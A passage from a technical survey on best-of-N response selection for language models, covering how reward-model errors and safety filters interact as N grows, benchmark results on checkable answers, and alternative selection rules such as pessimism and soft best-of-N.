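A random pick among the passing candidates would be unsafe 1% of the time at every N. In the middle column, the risk levels off at 50% because neither group has the heavier tail. In the last column, it approaches 100% because no safe candidate can score in the top 0.1%. The two cases are hard to tell apart up to N = 100.

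The general bounds can be loose. If t is the cutoff for the top 1%, A and B are both 0.5%, and the bounds at N = 100 are 24% and 76%.

### The toy and language-model experiments

Wachi and colleagues first simulated a case where the tails separate. Of all candidates, 39% were safe and passed, 1% were unsafe and passed, and the filter correctly rejected the other 60%. Among the candidates that passed, safe ones had a true reward of 0.8 and unsafe ones 0.2. The reward model's errors were normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for safe candidates and 1.0 for unsafe ones.

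When the selector didn't abstain, it returned an unsafe response 2.3% of the time at N = 1 and 99.96% at N = 8,192. Average true reward fell from 0.79 to 0.20. Choosing at random among the passing candidates kept the unsafe rate near 2.3%. When both groups had a standard deviation of 0.2, safety hacking disappeared by N = 32, because the safe candidates' higher true reward decided the ranking. When the unsafe group's standard deviation was 0.6, the unsafe rate at N = 8,192 was 69.7%.

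The language-model test used 714 harmful requests from three public collections. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small chat model, generated 256 responses to each. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, passed responses it rated at least 95% likely to be safe, and a reward model called Beaver ranked them. A separate classifier, from the HarmBench project, provided the labels used to count which responses were actually unsafe.

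The team then replaced Beaver with a Skywork reward model and kept everything else the same.

| Result, when the selector did not abstain | Beaver | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe response selected, N = 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Unsafe response selected, N = 256 | 13.4% | 6.8% |
| Share at N = 256 where no safe candidate passed | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Share at N = 256 where an unsafe candidate outscored the safe ones | 11.7% | 5.3% |

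Drawing more samples made the selected responses less safe with one reward model and safer with the other. Both models ranked the same passing responses, so the filter can't be the cause of the difference.

A likely reason is that Beaver was trained only on judgments of helpfulness, while a separate model handled harmfulness. A response that complies with a harmful request can look very helpful. Skywork's score seems to reflect harmlessness as well, and *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* used an earlier Skywork model as its harmlessness score. If this is right, keeping the attributes separate has a drawback, because the ranking score won't penalise harmful responses that the filter misses.

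The rise with Beaver is also far from the near-certainty of the toy problem. A second filter, ShieldGemma, gave a smaller increase, from 12.1% at N = 1 to 14.8% at N = 256, but the kind of failure changed. At N = 1, every failure was a case where no safe candidate had passed. At N = 256, such cases made up only 1.0 percentage point of the 14.8%. In the remaining 13.8 points, a safe candidate was available but not selected.

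These rates depend on the HarmBench classifier, which also makes mistakes, so some winners may be labelled "unsafe" only because the two classifiers disagree. A second judge, GPT-5 mini, rated responses for safety and usefulness together. Its average rating of the responses Beaver selected fell as N grew, while Beaver's own score rose.

### Limiting how far selection can concentrate

Wachi and colleagues propose to limit how strongly the selector favours the highest scores, which they measure with a coverage coefficient C. To compute C, they divide the selector's probability of returning each passing response by that response's probability under a random pick from the passing responses, then average the square of this ratio over random picks. C equals 1 when the selector ignores the reward score and grows as the selector concentrates on fewer responses.

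Let κ be the unsafe share of passing responses. They prove that

chance of safety hacking ≤ κ + √((C − 1)·κ·(1 − κ))

With κ = 1% and C = 2, the bound is 10.9% for any N. For best-of-N among N passing candidates with distinct scores, C is N²/(2N − 1), or about N/2, so the bound soon becomes useless as N grows.

Constrained pessimistic sampling (cPes) keeps C under a fixed limit. It clips the reward scores of the passing candidates, then draws one at random with probability proportional to how far its clipped score exceeds a cutoff, which depends on a parameter β. For four passing candidates with clipped scores of 0, 1, 2 and 4, the probabilities are 0%, 0%, 25% and 75% when β = 1, and 14%, 20%, 27% and 39% when β = 4. If the clipping range has width W, C can't exceed 1 + W/β.

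In the toy problem with β = 1, cPes returned an unsafe response between 1.5% and 2.4% of the time at every N. The theoretical upper limit there is about 34%, much higher than the observed rates. At β = 0.02, which comes closer to taking the maximum, the rate was 15.2% at N = 8,192.

Coverage control cannot repair a contaminated set of passing candidates. Even at C = 1, the selector returns an unsafe response with probability κ, and it cannot identify which responses the filter wrongly passed. Selecting less aggressively by score can also do harm. With the Skywork reward model at N = 256, cPes selected unsafe responses 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for plain constrained best-of-N, because high scores favoured safe responses in that case.

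### Penalties in place of a pass mark

Instead of discarding candidates, a selector can subtract a penalty for harm. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, rank candidates by

reward − λ × harm score

and choose λ from data. They draw several responses to a small set of prompts and estimate the average harm score that selection would produce at each λ. This average falls as λ rises, so a simple search finds the λ at which it meets a chosen limit. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, penalise only the part of the harm score above a threshold d:

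reward − λ × max(0, harm score − d)

An invented example shows how the rules differ. The threshold is 0.5.

| Response | Reward | Harm score | Pass mark | Plain penalty, λ = 5 | Plain penalty, λ = 20 | Penalty above 0.5 only, λ = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 0.80 | out | 5.00 | −7.00 | 0.00 |
| Y | 5 | 0.30 | 5.00 | 3.50 | −1.00 | 5.00 |
| Z | 7 | 0.45 | 7.00 | 4.75 | −2.00 | 7.00 |

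A plain penalty with λ = 5 selects the harmful X, and λ = 20 selects Y even though Z is also acceptable and more helpful. Setting λ = 10 would select Z, but no single λ is right for every prompt. Chittepu and colleagues also enforce their limit only on average, so many very safe responses can offset a few harmful ones.

In the paper's main test, with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the search gave λ = 0.6. When larger reward and harm models judged the responses, those selected without a penalty were rated very harmful, and raising λ to 2.0 reduced helpfulness for little extra safety. But ratings from GPT-4o mini hardly changed with λ. Its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, against 0.13 for the judge models, and the paper concludes that GPT-4o mini merges the two qualities. That is plausible, but it means the evidence for a benefit comes only from separate reward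 and harm models, the same kind of models that the method assumes.

The rule from Pandit and colleagues is close to a pass mark when λ is large. They prove that if at least one candidate has a harm score of d or less, and λ is at least the maximum reward divided by ε, the winner's harm score is at most d + ε. With rewards from 0 to 10 and ε = 0.1, the guarantee requires λ to be at least 100. The proof assumes that rewards are never negative. If they can be as low as minus the maximum, λ must be twice as large. If no candidate has a harm score of d or less, the rule still returns one, whereas a strict pass mark would return none.

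This guarantee concerns the harm score, so an unsafe response with a low harm score is not penalised. The rule is therefore open to safety hacking in the same way as a filter. Of 898 responses that the paper's harm model rated safe, human reviewers found 56 (6.2%) unsafe.

The best-of-N results nevertheless look good. Pandit and colleagues generated 10 responses to each of 80 prompts and had an expert review the response selected for each prompt. With their own safety-trained model, 76 of the 80 selected responses were safe (95%) and 73 were both safe and helpful. With a model trained by an earlier method, Safe-RLHF, 49 were safe and 44 were both.

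Most of that difference seems to come from training. In a separate test on prompts from the same collection, single responses from the two models were safe 93.6% and 64.0% of the time, so picking the best of ten changed little for either. Such training reduces the number of unsafe responses that reach the filter, which neither a pass mark nor a coverage limit can do.

The result doesn't contradict the findings on safety hacking. Four of the 80 winners were unsafe. That is 5%, about what a random pick among passing responses would give, but with so few prompts the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 12%. Ten samples are also too few to reveal a bad reward tail. In the worked example, the selector returns a safe response about 95% of the time at N = 10 but only 68% at N = 100.

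## Tests on answers that can be checked

The safety tests used classifiers and language models to label responses as unsafe, and those labels can be wrong. For some tasks, a program can check the answer instead, by comparing a maths answer with the known solution, running code against tests, or looking up the right option in a multiple-choice question. True reward is then 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so researchers can measure over-optimisation without a gold model.

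These tests measure only correctness. They don't account for tone, length or whether the explanation would help the person who asked, and a right answer with faulty reasoning gets full marks. A selector that gives up some correctness for brevity will score lower even if users would prefer its choices. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, found signs of this gap between correctness scores and user preference. They used nine reward models to train nine versions of a Llama model, then collected 12,190 votes from users who compared the models blind. A reward model's agreement with human preferences predicted the votes better than its ability to recognise correct answers did.

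### The PPE candidate pools

Frick and colleagues released their test data as Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). The part with checkable answers draws on five benchmarks:

- MMLU-Pro: multiple-choice questions on general knowledge
- GPQA: difficult multiple-choice science questions
- MATH: maths problems
- MBPP+: short Python functions, checked by running them
- IFEval: instructions that a program can verify, such as a word limit.

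Four language models (Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini) answered up to 500 prompts from each benchmark, 32 times per prompt. The team dropped most prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers were correct, leaving 2,555. Each remaining prompt has at least one right and one wrong answer, so a perfect selector would score 100% at N = 32. Accuracy on these prompts is therefore not comparable with ordinary benchmark scores.

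Gui and colleagues used the pools to test 13 learned reward models on all five tasks, for a total of 65 task–model pairs. For each pair, they calculated the exact expected accuracy at every N up to 32 and the "tail excess", which is the accuracy of the four highest-scoring candidates minus the accuracy of all 32. If 20 of the 32 candidates are correct but only two of the top four are, the tail excess is 50% − 62.5% = −12.5 points. The top four matter most when N is around 8, according to the quantile formula for V_N.

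The 13 reward models all date from 2024 or earlier. Later papers, such as *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) and *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), still use the same pools to test newer designs.

### Failures on code

Tail excess was positive for 59 of the 65 pairs. The six negative ones were all on MBPP+. In the table, "pairs ranked correctly" is how often the reward model scored a correct program above a wrong one.

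| Reward model | Pairs ranked correctly | Tail excess (points) | Best N | Accuracy lost from best N to N = 32 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 53.7% | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.4% | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 |
| Starling-7B | 38.7% | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46.4% | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
| InternLM2-7B | 45.2% | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Nemotron-340B | 47.7% | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |

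Only Eurus shows a rise followed by a fall too large to be noise (95% interval for the fall, 1.8 to 10.0 points). For the four models whose best N is 1, selecting at any larger N did worse than a random pick. A random pick was correct about 57% of the time, while accuracy at N = 32 was about 40% with Starling and InternLM2-7B and about 49% with Nemotron. The losses for Skywork and InternLM2-1.8B were not significant after Gui and colleagues corrected for the number of tests.

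Errors independent of quality can't produce this result, so these reward models must have overrated some wrong programs because of something those programs had in common. Gui and colleagues compared wrong programs that scored in the top four with other wrong programs. The top-scoring ones were about 13% longer and more often had valid syntax, a description of the function and explanatory text outside the code. They contained examples or assertions less often. This comparison doesn't show which feature raised the score.

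Length bias may explain some of the reward models' errors. Frick and colleagues included in their comparison a rule that always picks the longer response, and on MBPP+ it chose the correct program in only 31% of pairs. Picking the shorter response would therefore have been right about 69% of the time, more often than every learned reward model they tested except OffsetBias, which reached 74%. OffsetBias's developers had trained it on data meant to reduce such biases.

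The prompts may have made the problem worse. Some base models kept writing nearly identical programs, so Frick and colleagues asked for comments explaining each part of the code. This made the candidates more varied, but it may also have given the reward models more surface differences to reward. MBPP+ is also the only coding benchmark of the five, and results may differ for larger programs. Some separate evidence suggests that code is hard for selectors. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) trained a small language model to choose among candidates and found larger and more reliable gains in maths than in code.

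The results also depended on the base model. On MBPP+, Eurus had a tail excess of +13.0 points for programs by Llama 3 8B, and its accuracy fell 1.1 points from its peak. For programs by Claude 3 Haiku, its tail excess was −12.7 points and its accuracy fell 17.8 points from its peak. Each of the other five reward models also had a positive tail excess for some base models and a negative one for others. An N that is safe for one base model may therefore be unsafe for another, even with the same reward model and task.

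A reward model can also avoid a decline and still help little. Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, compared reward models at N = 32 with a rule that always returns the response in the same position, such as the 17th, choosing whichever position did best in hindsight. The reward model did worse in 30 of 70 tests, five of which used the length rule. Position is unrelated to quality, but with about 500 prompts the best of 32 positions should beat a random pick by roughly four points by chance. In many of these tests, then, scoring 32 candidates gained less than about four points.

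### ArmoRM and Nemotron-340B

Two of the 13 reward models, ArmoRM (with its prompt-dependent weights) and Nemotron-340B (NVIDIA's larger HelpSteer2 model), score several attributes. The other 11 give a single overall score.

The next table gives AUC figures from Frick and colleagues. AUC is roughly the chance that a correct answer scores higher than a wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

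| Task | ArmoRM | Nemotron-340B | Single-score models, median | Single-score models, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.663 | 0.542–0.792 |
| MATH | 0.659 | 0.660 | 0.665 | 0.527–0.760 |
| GPQA | 0.549 | 0.570 | 0.547 | 0.506–0.603 |
| MBPP+ | 0.538 | 0.506 | 0.537 | 0.400–0.710 |
| IFEval | 0.573 | 0.587 | 0.556 | 0.519–0.605 |

Both multi-attribute models are close to the single-score median on every task, and their best-of-N results also look close to it. Averaged over tasks and base models, the response selected at N = 32 was correct 57.6% of the time with Nemotron and 56.6% with ArmoRM. The single-score models ranged from 47.6% to 64.2%, with a median of 55.3%.

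This comparison is not controlled, because the models differ in size, training data and the language model they started from. Two models are also too few to represent an approach. Nemotron has more than 40 times as many parameters as ArmoRM, yet it failed on code and ArmoRM did not. Single-score models had both the best and the worst results on code. Even within one family, the 7-billion-parameter InternLM2 model lost 17.1 points on MBPP+, while the 20-billion-parameter one had a positive tail excess.

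The published figures also give only one result per model, so they don't show whether Nemotron's correctness score was inaccurate for the programs or whether another attribute outweighed it. Without knowing that, we can't tell whether a different aggregation rule would have prevented the loss. The figures do show that training on attribute ratings doesn't by itself protect against selecting worse answers.

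### A maths test with 256 answers per problem

A pool of 32 answers can't reveal a problem that appears only at larger N. Gui and colleagues therefore used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to generate 256 answers to each of 500 problems from MATH and 1,319 from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They scored the answers with four reward models of 1 to 8 billion parameters.

When the reward models were given both the question and the answer, as usual, none showed a statistically supported decline on either set. Some curves dipped slightly after an early peak, but noise could explain these dips.

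The team then showed the reward models only the answer. Tulu-3 8B reached its best result on MATH at N = 4 and then lost 6.0 points by N = 256. The other three reward models had no supported decline on MATH, and none of the four had one on GSM8K.

Hiding the question had also changed the format. These reward models expect a user's question followed by an assistant's reply, but the answer-only version presented the answer as the user's message. To separate the effects of the two changes, the team ran two more versions in the usual format, one with a placeholder instead of the question and one with the question from a different problem.

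| Reward model | Input with the answer | Pairs ranked correctly | Best N | Drop by N = 256 in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3 8B | Its question | 74.1% | 64 | 0.5 (−1.2 to 2.2) |
| Tulu-3 8B | Nothing | 58.1% | 4 | 6.0 (3.2 to 8.8) |
| Tulu-3 8B | A placeholder | 69.8% | 96 | 0.8 (−0.7 to 2.3) |
| Tulu-3 8B | A different question | 61.3% | 16 | 1.0 (−1.4 to 3.4) |
| Skywork 4B | Its question | 81.2% | 256 | none |
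| Skywork 4B | Nothing | 79.9% | 256 | none |
| Skywork 4B | A placeholder | 79.2% | 256 | none |
| Skywork 4B | A different question | 63.9% | 8 | 2.3 (−0.3 to 4.8) |

Tulu's large decline disappeared with the placeholder, even though the placeholder gave it no more information about the question than the answer-only version did. The missing question therefore can't be the whole cause, and the changed format is now the leading explanation. But no version kept the question while moving the answer into the user's message, so the experiment can't show whether the format change is enough to cause the decline or whether the question must also be missing.

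The answer checker may also have contributed to the failure. It required an exact match to a final answer in a marked box. In the failing case, Tulu's top-scoring 1% of answers had such a box 2.6 points less often than the rest, and their accuracy was 3.1 points below average. Some answers marked wrong may have been correct but not in the required format. The top answers were also slightly shorter than the others, so a preference for length doesn't explain this failure.

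The exact curve peaks at N = 3, which suggests that quality starts to fall at around the 75th percentile of scores, so the defect was not confined to the very top of the ranking. The practical lesson for anyone running BoN is to check that the reward model receives its input in the format it was trained on, because a mistake there can turn a working reward model into one that over-optimises after a few samples.

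### Auditing the top-scored candidates

Gui and colleagues turned tail excess into a procedure for choosing N:

1. Collect a pool of candidates for each prompt and label each one as correct or wrong.
2. Split the prompts into two halves.
3. On the first half, compute the tail excess. If it is negative, cap N at the value that gave the best accuracy on that half. Otherwise keep N = 32.
4. Measure the effect of the cap on the second half, then swap the halves and repeat.

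Using separate halves matters because the best N on any one set of prompts is partly luck.

The 65 task–model pairs gave 130 such checks. In nine of them, eight on MBPP+ and one on GPQA, a cap chosen on one half reliably improved accuracy on the other. Tail excess predicted these nine cases with an AUC of 0.983. Here, AUC is the chance that a case where the cap helps gets a higher risk score than a case where it doesn't.

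Rank accuracy, the share of correct–wrong pairs in the right order, did almost as well, at 0.972. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.003 to 0.042, so the test doesn't establish that using only the top of the ranking works better than using all of it. Comparing nine cases with 121 gives 1,089 comparisons, of which about 19 were in the wrong order using the top of the ranking and about 30 using rank accuracy.

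The close result makes sense because the reward models that failed on code were poor at ranking programs overall. Four of the six ranked fewer than half of the pairs correctly, and the other two barely more than half. The theory's more worrying case, a reward model that ranks well overall but fails at the very top, did not appear in these pools. Rank accuracy also did well in Viola's analysis, where pairwise accuracy tracked the losses at N = 32 more closely than the other two statistics compared on PPE.

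The spread of the highest scores, which needs no labels, was a poor predictor, with an AUC of 0.355. Both useful measures therefore need labels, either from checkable answers or from paid annotators. With those labels, a developer can also plot accuracy against N directly, so tail excess is mainly useful for avoiding a cap on N based on a chance dip in accuracy.

Compared with always using N = 32, the caps raised accuracy by an average of 0.85 points across all 65 pairs and 9.2 points across the six with negative tail excess. Those six account for essentially all of the overall improvement. For four of them the best N was 1, so most of the benefit came from not using the reward model. This is still useful to know before deployment, but it is different from finding a best N in the middle of the range.

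### What RewardBench 2 adds

Developers often choose a reward model by its benchmark score before they have labelled candidates of their own. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works for BoN. Its benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factuality, maths and safety. On most prompts the reward model must pick the one good response out of four, so guessing scores 25%.

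The team then generated 16 responses per prompt on seven other tests, six of them with largely checkable answers, and used 113 reward models to select among them. A reward model's average benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with its average best-of-16 result. Scores on the factuality part of the benchmark were the best single predictor, and scores on the maths part predicted results in both maths and coding especially well.

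A correlation over such a wide range of reward models is less useful for choosing between good ones. The paper lists results for 17 reward models, some of which the team deliberately trained on reversed preferences. The correlation between benchmark score and best-of-N result is about 0.92 across all 17, but about 0.66 without the two weakest. One reward model that scored 66.7 on the benchmark had a best-of-N result of 50.0, barely above the 49.8 of a model that scored 42.0 and below the 53.6 of one that scored 60.0.

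Viola makes the same point mathematically. With 113 candidates, a correlation below 0.987 doesn't by itself rule out the worst possible choice. This is a worst-case result, but it is a reason to test the few leading reward models directly.

The base model may also limit the result. Malik and colleagues deliberately used a fairly weak one, because stronger models got so many of the 16 answers right that the choice of reward model made little difference. They also kept N at 16, so the correlation doesn't show whether performance saturates or declines as N grows.

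Benchmark scores predicted the results of reinforcement learning less well. BoN uses only the order of the reward model's scores, but training also depends on how far apart they are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that even a perfectly accurate reward model can make training extremely slow if it gives likely responses nearly equal scores. Malik and colleagues point to another cause, a mismatch between the model being trained and the one the reward model started from. Of their 17 reward models, the one with the highest benchmark score also gave the best BoN result, but training against it raised the base model's average only from 54.1 to 54.5. Several lower-scoring reward models raised it to about 60.

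## Selection rules meant to prevent over-optimisation

If an audit of the top-scored answers shows that a smaller N would work better, a developer can either reduce N or keep it large and change how the selector uses the scores. Theorists disagree about whether plain best-of-N needs replacing, largely because they measure success differently.

### Success as expected reward

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, compare the expected true reward of a selector's responses with that of an ideal selector's. They assume that scores and true rewards both lie between 0 and a maximum R, and measure the reward model's error by ε, the root-mean-square gap between score and true reward over the base model's ordinary responses.

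The analysis also depends on coverage, which reflects how often the base model produces the responses an ideal selector would return. Coverage is measured by C, the ratio of a response's probability under the ideal selector to its probability under the base model, averaged over the ideal selector's responses. A low C means good coverage. If 10% of the base model's answers are correct and the ideal selector returns one of those at random, C is 10.

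Coverage and accuracy limit every selection method. For C of 16 or more, any method has a worst case in which it falls short of the ideal by at least ε√C/4. For BoN with a large enough N, Huang and colleagues prove that the shortfall is at most, up to a constant factor,

R·C·log(R/ε)/N + ε√N

The first term covers the risk that N draws include no good response, and it shrinks as N grows. The second covers scoring errors. BoN makes any response at most N times as likely as it is under the base model, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error on selected responses is at most ε√N.

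A hypothetical example shows how the second term can arise. Suppose 99% of responses have a true reward of 0.5 and are scored correctly, while the other 1% are worthless (true reward 0) but score slightly above 0.5. Then ε is 0.05, and a random pick loses 0.005 on average. The highest-scoring of 100 responses is worthless 63% of the time, for an average loss of 0.32.

Even with the best N, BoN's worst-case shortfall shrinks only as ε^(2/3), whereas the best possible method's shrinks as ε. If the error ε became 1,000 times smaller, the shortfall would fall by a factor of about 100 with BoN and 1,000 with the best method. This gap disappears when the largest probability ratio is close to the average one. The two ratios are equal for right-or-wrong answers, so BoN with a well-chosen N is close to optimal in that case.

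These are worst cases. They don't imply that every reward model makes BoN decline, and with independent normal errors it never does.

### Success as win rate

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) argues that expected reward is often an artificial target, because people usually supply comparisons rather than numbers. It instead measures how often the selected response is truly better than a fresh draw from the base model, counting ties as half. It describes the reward model by its pairwise error e, roughly the share of random response pairs that the model orders wrongly. Unlike ε, e depends only on how the scores rank the responses, as BoN's choice does.

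Their measure of coverage is also milder. It is the part of the ideal selector's probability that exceeds M times the base model's. In the case with 10% correct answers, this excess is one half at M = 5 and zero from M = 10 onwards. Up to a constant factor, BoN's shortfall in win rate is at most

N·e·log(1/e) + the excess at M = N/log(1/e)

Sriraman and Block prove that, in the worst case, no method can beat BoN with the best N by more than a logarithmic factor.

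The two results are compatible. BoN is suboptimal for expected reward in cases that involve rare responses of very high quality, which hardly affect win rate. On average, a response from the top 1% beats 99.5% of fresh draws, and one from the top 0.01% beats 99.995%. The difference in quality matters to anyone who wants an occasional exceptional response, but it changes win rate by less than half a percentage point. For right-or-wrong answers, expected reward and win rate agree.

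Over-optimisation remains under both measures because the error term grows with N. Neither bound is precise enough to choose N. In the maths test with 256 answers per problem, Skywork 4B misordered about 19% of pairs with one correct and one wrong answer. With e = 0.19 and the constant factor ignored, the error term exceeds 1 at N = 4, which makes the bound uninformative, but Skywork 4B's accuracy was highest at N = 256.

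The win-rate result is also weaker when the opponent is a different model. If that model is 50 times as likely as the base model to produce some responses, the error term is 50 times larger.

Sriraman and Block propose choosing at random from the top N/M candidates, rounded up. M sets the strength of selection, and a larger N only makes the cutoff more accurate. The rule takes no more compute than BoN. In the earlier invented example, where the reward model overrates its top 2% of responses, plain BoN was correct at most 65.2% of the time. At large N, picking at random from the top half (M = 2) is correct about 68% of the time, but this falls to 62% for the top tenth (M = 10) and 30% for the top fiftieth (M = 50), so M still needs tuning.

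### One candidate set under several rules

Soft best-of-N also replaces the maximum with a random choice. It draws one candidate with probability proportional to e^(score/τ), where τ is the temperature. The rule approaches plain BoN as τ approaches zero, and a uniformly random choice as τ becomes very large.

Like the constrained pessimistic sampling used after a safety filter, Huang and colleagues' own remedy, inference-time pessimism, uses weights that grow linearly with the score instead of exponentially. It returns a candidate with probability proportional to how far its score exceeds a cutoff. The cutoff is the score at which this excess averages β across all candidates, counting those below the cutoff as zero.

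In the next example, with invented numbers, the selector uses the mean of two attributes, helpfulness and correctness. The user needs both, so the true reward is the lower of the two.

| Candidate | Helpfulness | Correctness | Mean score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 9 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| X | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Y | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Z | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For pessimism with β = 1, the cutoff is 2.67. W, X and Y exceed it by 2.33, 1.33 and 0.33, which add up to 4, or an average of 1 over the four candidates. The last column below shows the expected reward if W's score of 5 were accurate.

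| Rule | W | X | Y | Z | Expected true reward | If W deserved 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BoN | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Soft, τ = 1 | 66% | 24% | 9% | 1% | 1.90 | 4.53 |
| Soft, τ = 2 | 47% | 29% | 17% | 6% | 2.21 | 4.11 |
| Pessimism, β = 1 | 58% | 33% | 8% | 0% | 2.17 | 4.50 |
| Pessimism, β = 2 | 46% | 33% | 21% | 0% | 2.42 | 4.25 |
| Random choice from the top two | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 2.50 | 4.50 |
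| Random pick | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 2.25 | 3.25 |

All the cautious rules reduce the damage when W's score is inflated, but lose reward when the score is right. Several still do worse than a random pick when W is overrated, because W remains their most likely choice.

### What smoothing guarantees

*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, published at the ICLR conference in 2026, analyses soft selection. If scores run from 0 to R, its KL divergence from the base model is at most

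log( N / (1 + (N − 1)e^(−R/τ)) )

This limit never exceeds R/τ, however large N is. With R = 1, τ = 0.5 and N = 64, it is 1.90, compared with 3.17 from the usual formula for plain BoN.

The paper also bounds the shortfall in expected reward. The error part of the bound depends on the single largest scoring error with plain BoN, whereas with soft selection it depends on an average that gives large errors less weight as τ rises. But the soft-selection bound has an additional term, τ·log(1/q), where q is the probability that the base model produces one of its best possible responses. If q is 1%, this term is 4.6τ. The soft-selection bound is lower under some conditions, but this doesn't prove that soft selection performs better, because both bounds are only upper limits on the shortfall.

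*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* tested a small model, OLMo-2 1B, on prompts designed to expose unsafe behaviour, with a language model as the judge. When the Beaver reward model scored the responses, quality fell at large N, and smoothing reduced the fall. The paper treats Beaver as a weak reward model and ArmoRM as a strong one. But quality may have fallen because Beaver scored only helpfulness, as in the safety-filter tests.

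### How pessimism performed

Up to a constant factor, the shortfall of inference-time pessimism is at most

ε√C + βC + ε²/β

Setting β = ε/√C makes all three terms equal, and the total then matches the limit for any method. The guarantee holds however large N becomes, but performance can still fall as N grows if it starts out better than the guarantee.

The rule needs roughly R/β samples, ignoring a logarithmic factor, whereas reproducing exponential weights with the same β by rejection sampling can take e^(R/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.1, that is about 10 samples for the rule and about 22,000 for exponential weights.

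Huang and colleagues tested the rule on right-or-wrong questions. The table shows the percentage gain in accuracy over a single response from Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model. Each cell lists plain BoN at N = 8,192 first and pessimism second.

| Task | OASST, 1.4B | Gemma-RM, 2B | Llama-RM, 3B | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −5.6 / 0.9 | 4.1 / 5.6 | 12.1 / 12.0 | 13.1 / 12.4 |
| MMLU, maths and chemistry | −5.6 / −0.7 | 7.6 / 14.3 | 25.4 / 24.5 | 16.2 / 21.1 |
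| MATH | 3.3 / 3.4 | 15.4 / 18.4 | 41.7 / 41.5 | 21.7 / 26.7 |

Pessimism prevented the loss on GSM8K with OASST, the smallest reward model, but many other differences are within the margin of error. The comparison also favours pessimism, because the team picked the best β but did not tune N for BoN. Sriraman and Block note that BoN with the best N mostly did better, in accuracy or in the number of samples needed. This fits the theory, which predicts little room for improvement on right-or-wrong answers. Pessimism should help most when answers have many grades of quality, but this setting remains largely untested.

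### Tuning the strength of selection

Every rule so far has a setting that someone must choose. HedgeTune, from Khalaf and colleagues, chooses it from responses that have both a proxy score and a true reward, which may come from a more expensive judge. It converts the proxy scores to percentiles u and finds the setting at which stronger selection stops helping. For BoN, this is the N that solves

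∫₀¹ Q(u)·(1 + N log u)·u^(N−1) du = 0

The left side is the rate at which the expected true reward, V_N, changes with N. For soft selection, the corresponding condition is that true reward and score percentile have zero covariance among the selected responses.

In a simulation with 60,000 responses to one prompt, Khalaf and colleagues reversed the relation between proxy and true reward in the top 5% of scores. Tuned soft selection achieved about 10% more true reward than plain BoN from about N = 50 upwards. They then trained small reward models on a gold model's labels and tested them on 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. In these tests too, tuning avoided a decline in the gold score. When a proxy consistently opposed the gold score, the best setting ignored the proxy.

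HedgeTune relies on the theorem that true reward has at most one turning point. The earlier counterexample showed that this theorem is too strong, so HedgeTune's root-finding step could stop at the wrong turning point. Computing V_N for every N from the same labels avoids this problem.

The paper's other method, Best-of-Poisson, randomises N. It draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs plain BoN with that many samples. When scores are evenly distributed, this comes within 0.007 in KL of the best possible trade-off between proxy score and KL. Its advantage over soft best-of-N is that it has one setting instead of two. True reward also collapsed when μ was too large, so the method does not prevent over-optimisation by itself.

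### Choosing N from logged data

Companies often have one response per prompt and one observed outcome, such as a user's rating. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, show how to choose N from such logs:

1. Draw extra responses to each logged prompt and score them. They need no labels.
2. Use them to estimate u, the share of responses that score below the logged one.
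3. Weight the logged outcome by N·u^(N−1), which is how many times likelier BoN is than the base model to return that response.
4. Predict the outcomes of BoN's choices with a separate model, and use the weighted outcomes to correct that model's errors.
5. For each N, compute a lower confidence bound on the improvement over a single response. Choose the N with the highest bound, or N = 1 if no bound is positive.

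The bounds hold for all candidate values of N at once. With enough data, the selected N is therefore no worse than a single response, at roughly the chosen confidence level (such as 95%), even if the prediction model is wrong.

Precision falls quickly as N grows because few logged responses rank high enough to resemble BoN's choices. By a standard formula for weighted data, 1,000 logged outcomes carry about as much information as 234 equally weighted ones at N = 8, but only 8 at N = 256. The prediction model can recover some of the lost precision, but in one simulation the 95% interval still widened from 0.05 at N = 8 to 0.46 at N = 256.

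On GSM8K, the method tracked the true accuracy of best-of-N for three base models and two reward models. At N = 256, intervals from weighting alone were 1.7 to 5.5 times as wide as the method's. With Qwen3.5-4B as the base model and OASST as the reward model, a fixed N = 256 often gave worse answers than a single draw. Choosing N by the lower bound led to fewer harmful choices than choosing it by the highest estimate.

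HedgeTune needs a true reward for every response in its calibration set, whereas this method needs only one per prompt. If a developer can label every response in each pool, capping N with the top-score audit is simpler.

### Penalising unfamiliar responses

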